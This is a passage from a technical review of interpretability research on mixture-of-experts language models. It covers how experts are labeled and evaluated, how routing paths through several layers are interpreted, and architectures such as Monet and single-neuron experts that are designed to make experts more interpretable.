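Herbst and colleagues then described hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3 and ERNIE 4.5. They measured an expert's effect on a token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, generated a one-sentence label for each expert from 20 of the passages where its effect was largest. Gemini then classified 20 other passages by whether they fitted the label. Half were strong examples for that expert and half were strong examples for other experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

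One sub-network in OLMoE's last layer promotes closing brackets in LaTeX. Another, in an early layer, responds to parts of chemical names such as "amine". A few specialise in something closer to a subject, such as one that mostly handles patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these sub-networks are "fine-grained task experts", specialised neither in broad fields such as biology nor in particular tokens.

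To support this, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each sub-network promotes differ from its layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, and they took this as a sign that the sub-networks have narrow tasks. But splitting a cluster can only reveal differences, so finer clusters would give higher scores even if the tasks were broad.

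A causal check used new prompts based on the labels of 30 sub-networks in OLMoE. Each prompt contained a word that should activate one sub-network, which should then promote a particular next word. On most prompts, that sub-network was among the eight largest contributors to the promoted word. On prompts written for other sub-networks, the router left it out 80% of the time.

The second figure is unremarkable because OLMoE leaves out 56 of its 64 sub-networks (87.5%) for every token. Since it uses only eight, being among the top eight contributors means little more than being selected. The prompts therefore show mainly that the labels predict routing. The contributions are attributions, and Herbst and colleagues didn't switch off any sub-network to test how the model performed without it. They recommend such ablations before anyone relies on a label.

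### Narrow tasks or unrelated mixtures

Lasy and colleagues tested the same way of writing labels on ordinary cases instead of the strongest ones. They counted a passage as positive if the router chose the sub-network anywhere in it, and only 15% of passages were positive. The labels' average F1 score was 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. Always answering yes would score 0.26 on this test and 0.67 on the original one. So the labels describe what a sub-network does when its effect is greatest, but miss most of what it does otherwise. For example, one Qwen3 label concerns the administrative geography of Iran, a topic too rare to account for one token in 16.

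Their own explanation is that each expert handles many unrelated things, much as a neuron does in superposition. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters of related meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for a random selection, so they are somewhat related but far from a single subject. One expert responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices. Labels written from each expert's 45 most predictive features scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b.

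Zhuo and colleagues found much clearer specialisation in Qwen3. They trained SAEs with about a million features on the output of three layers. This output is a weighted sum of the sub-networks' outputs, so they could calculate how much each sub-network contributes to each feature. For 85% to 93% of the features, only one or two sub-networks contributed at least a fifth of the total each.

A language model sorted the 128 sub-networks in layer 30 by the features they mainly drive. It assigned 28 to computing, 20 to mathematics and reasoning, and 21 to the form of the text, such as punctuation and layout. One computing sub-network specialised in Java, which accounted for 87% of its sampled features, compared with 2% of features from the others. Another covered web pages.

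The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Zhuo and colleagues measured what a sub-network contributes, giving rare and common features equal weight. Lasy and colleagues measured when the router chooses it. A sub-network can supply most of a model's Java features even if the router chooses it mostly for other text. Some mixing of topics also appears in Qwen3, where one sub-network covers both algorithms and muscle exercises.

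Zhuo and colleagues propose removing a sub-network to test whether this impairs its own features most, but they haven't done so. Lasy and colleagues cite other work in which disabling a few mixture-of-experts experts switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. This supports the claim that those experts, as a group, affect refusals, but doesn't show that they have no other function.

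A clear effect of routing may not come from what the router has learned. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic and counting. They found that mixture-of-experts layers can shift computation from the MLP to attention, but that a router frozen at random settings caused nearly the same shift.

### Paths through several layers

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret a token's path through several layers of a mixture-of-experts model, rather than a single expert. In gpt-oss-20b, they recorded the highest-weighted expert in each of nine middle layers for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths had related meanings, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. In Qwen3, a colon took different paths in a time of day and in a line of Python.

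With 32 choices in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. Two tokens that take the same path probably have very similar vectors, so we would expect them to be related. A better test split each vector into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that can't. Nearly all clusters based on either part were interpretable. But ten tokens from a cluster included 4.3 different ones on average when the clusters were based on the part that affects the scores, and only 1.1 when they were based on the other part. The router therefore seems to respond more to a word's function in its context than to the word itself.

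### Towards one neuron each

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model may cover many subjects because the model has too few experts to give each subject its own. If so, models with more experts should have more specialised ones. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found this in image models, where experts became steadily less polysemantic as their number rose from 32 to 1,024.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 mixture-of-experts experts in each layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so their horizontal version combines 512 first halves with 512 second halves:

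Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to first half i, Vⱼ and cⱼ to second half j, and σ is the activation function. Changing one half alters 512 combinations, so they are not independent. A vertical version splits each sub-network into left and right halves instead. Park and colleagues report that they could remove knowledge of chosen subjects and languages without harming general performance. Their examples are less pure than the labels suggest. One labelled "chemical compounds" responds to "SO2", but also to products named "Formula F1" and "Formula F2".

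Monet performs slightly worse than dense models. Across three sizes, the vertical version averaged 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points lower on standard tests than slightly smaller dense models with the same training, and the horizontal version scored lower still. By comparison, replacing the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions lowered its average from 57.1% to 47.3%. Monet also computes every expert half for every token, so it loses the usual computational saving of mixture-of-experts models.

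In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) kept larger sub-networks but made the activations inside them sparse. They report performance comparable to dense models.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) changed the sub-networks so that each writes to its own single coordinate of the residual stream. Each layer has 768 sub-networks of eight neurons, and 38 of them run for each token. A language model described what activates each coordinate of the layer's output. The score in the table measures how much better a description fits its own coordinate than a description of another coordinate does.

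| Design | Loss on new text | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.45 | 0.38 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| One coordinate per sub-network | 2.42 | 0.52 |

The new design made coordinates easier to describe, but its loss was 0.2 higher than the standard mixture of experts, so it gives a typical token about 18% less probability. The standard design had the least readable coordinates of the three because all its sub-networks write to the same coordinates. Sparse routing may make the neurons inside a sub-network clearer, as Herbst and colleagues argue, but it doesn't make the layer's output clearer.

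Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each mixture-of-experts expert to one neuron and removed its activation function:

y = Σ gᵢ vᵢ (wᵢ · x), summed over the selected neurons

Here wᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's input and output vectors, and gᵢ is its weight from the router. The layer is still nonlinear because the choice of neurons depends on x. Schug found that this design matched or beat dense and standard mixture-of-experts models trained with the same amount of computation. At the largest training budget, its perplexity was 18.2, and putting an activation function back raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1. The drawback is the memory required, since the largest models use less than 0.1% of their MLP weights for any one token. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

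To interpret the design, Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and compared the sets of neurons it selected for different words. The set for "dog" was similar to those for "cat", "bunny" and "mouse", but the sets most similar to that for "wore" belonged to words with no clear connection to it. Because these results are about sets of neurons, they don't show that each neuron has one meaning.

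### Splitting a dense model after training

Researchers can also divide the neurons of a trained dense model into groups that tend to be active together, and then run only some groups for each token. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which kept over 95% of the original performance on a range of language tasks while using 10% to 30% of the MLP weights. It works best with ReLU neurons, which are exactly zero on most tokens, and less well with the smoother activation functions in most current models. This performance shows that the groups are a good guide to which neurons matter for a token, but a group can be useful in this way without having a meaning that a person could name.
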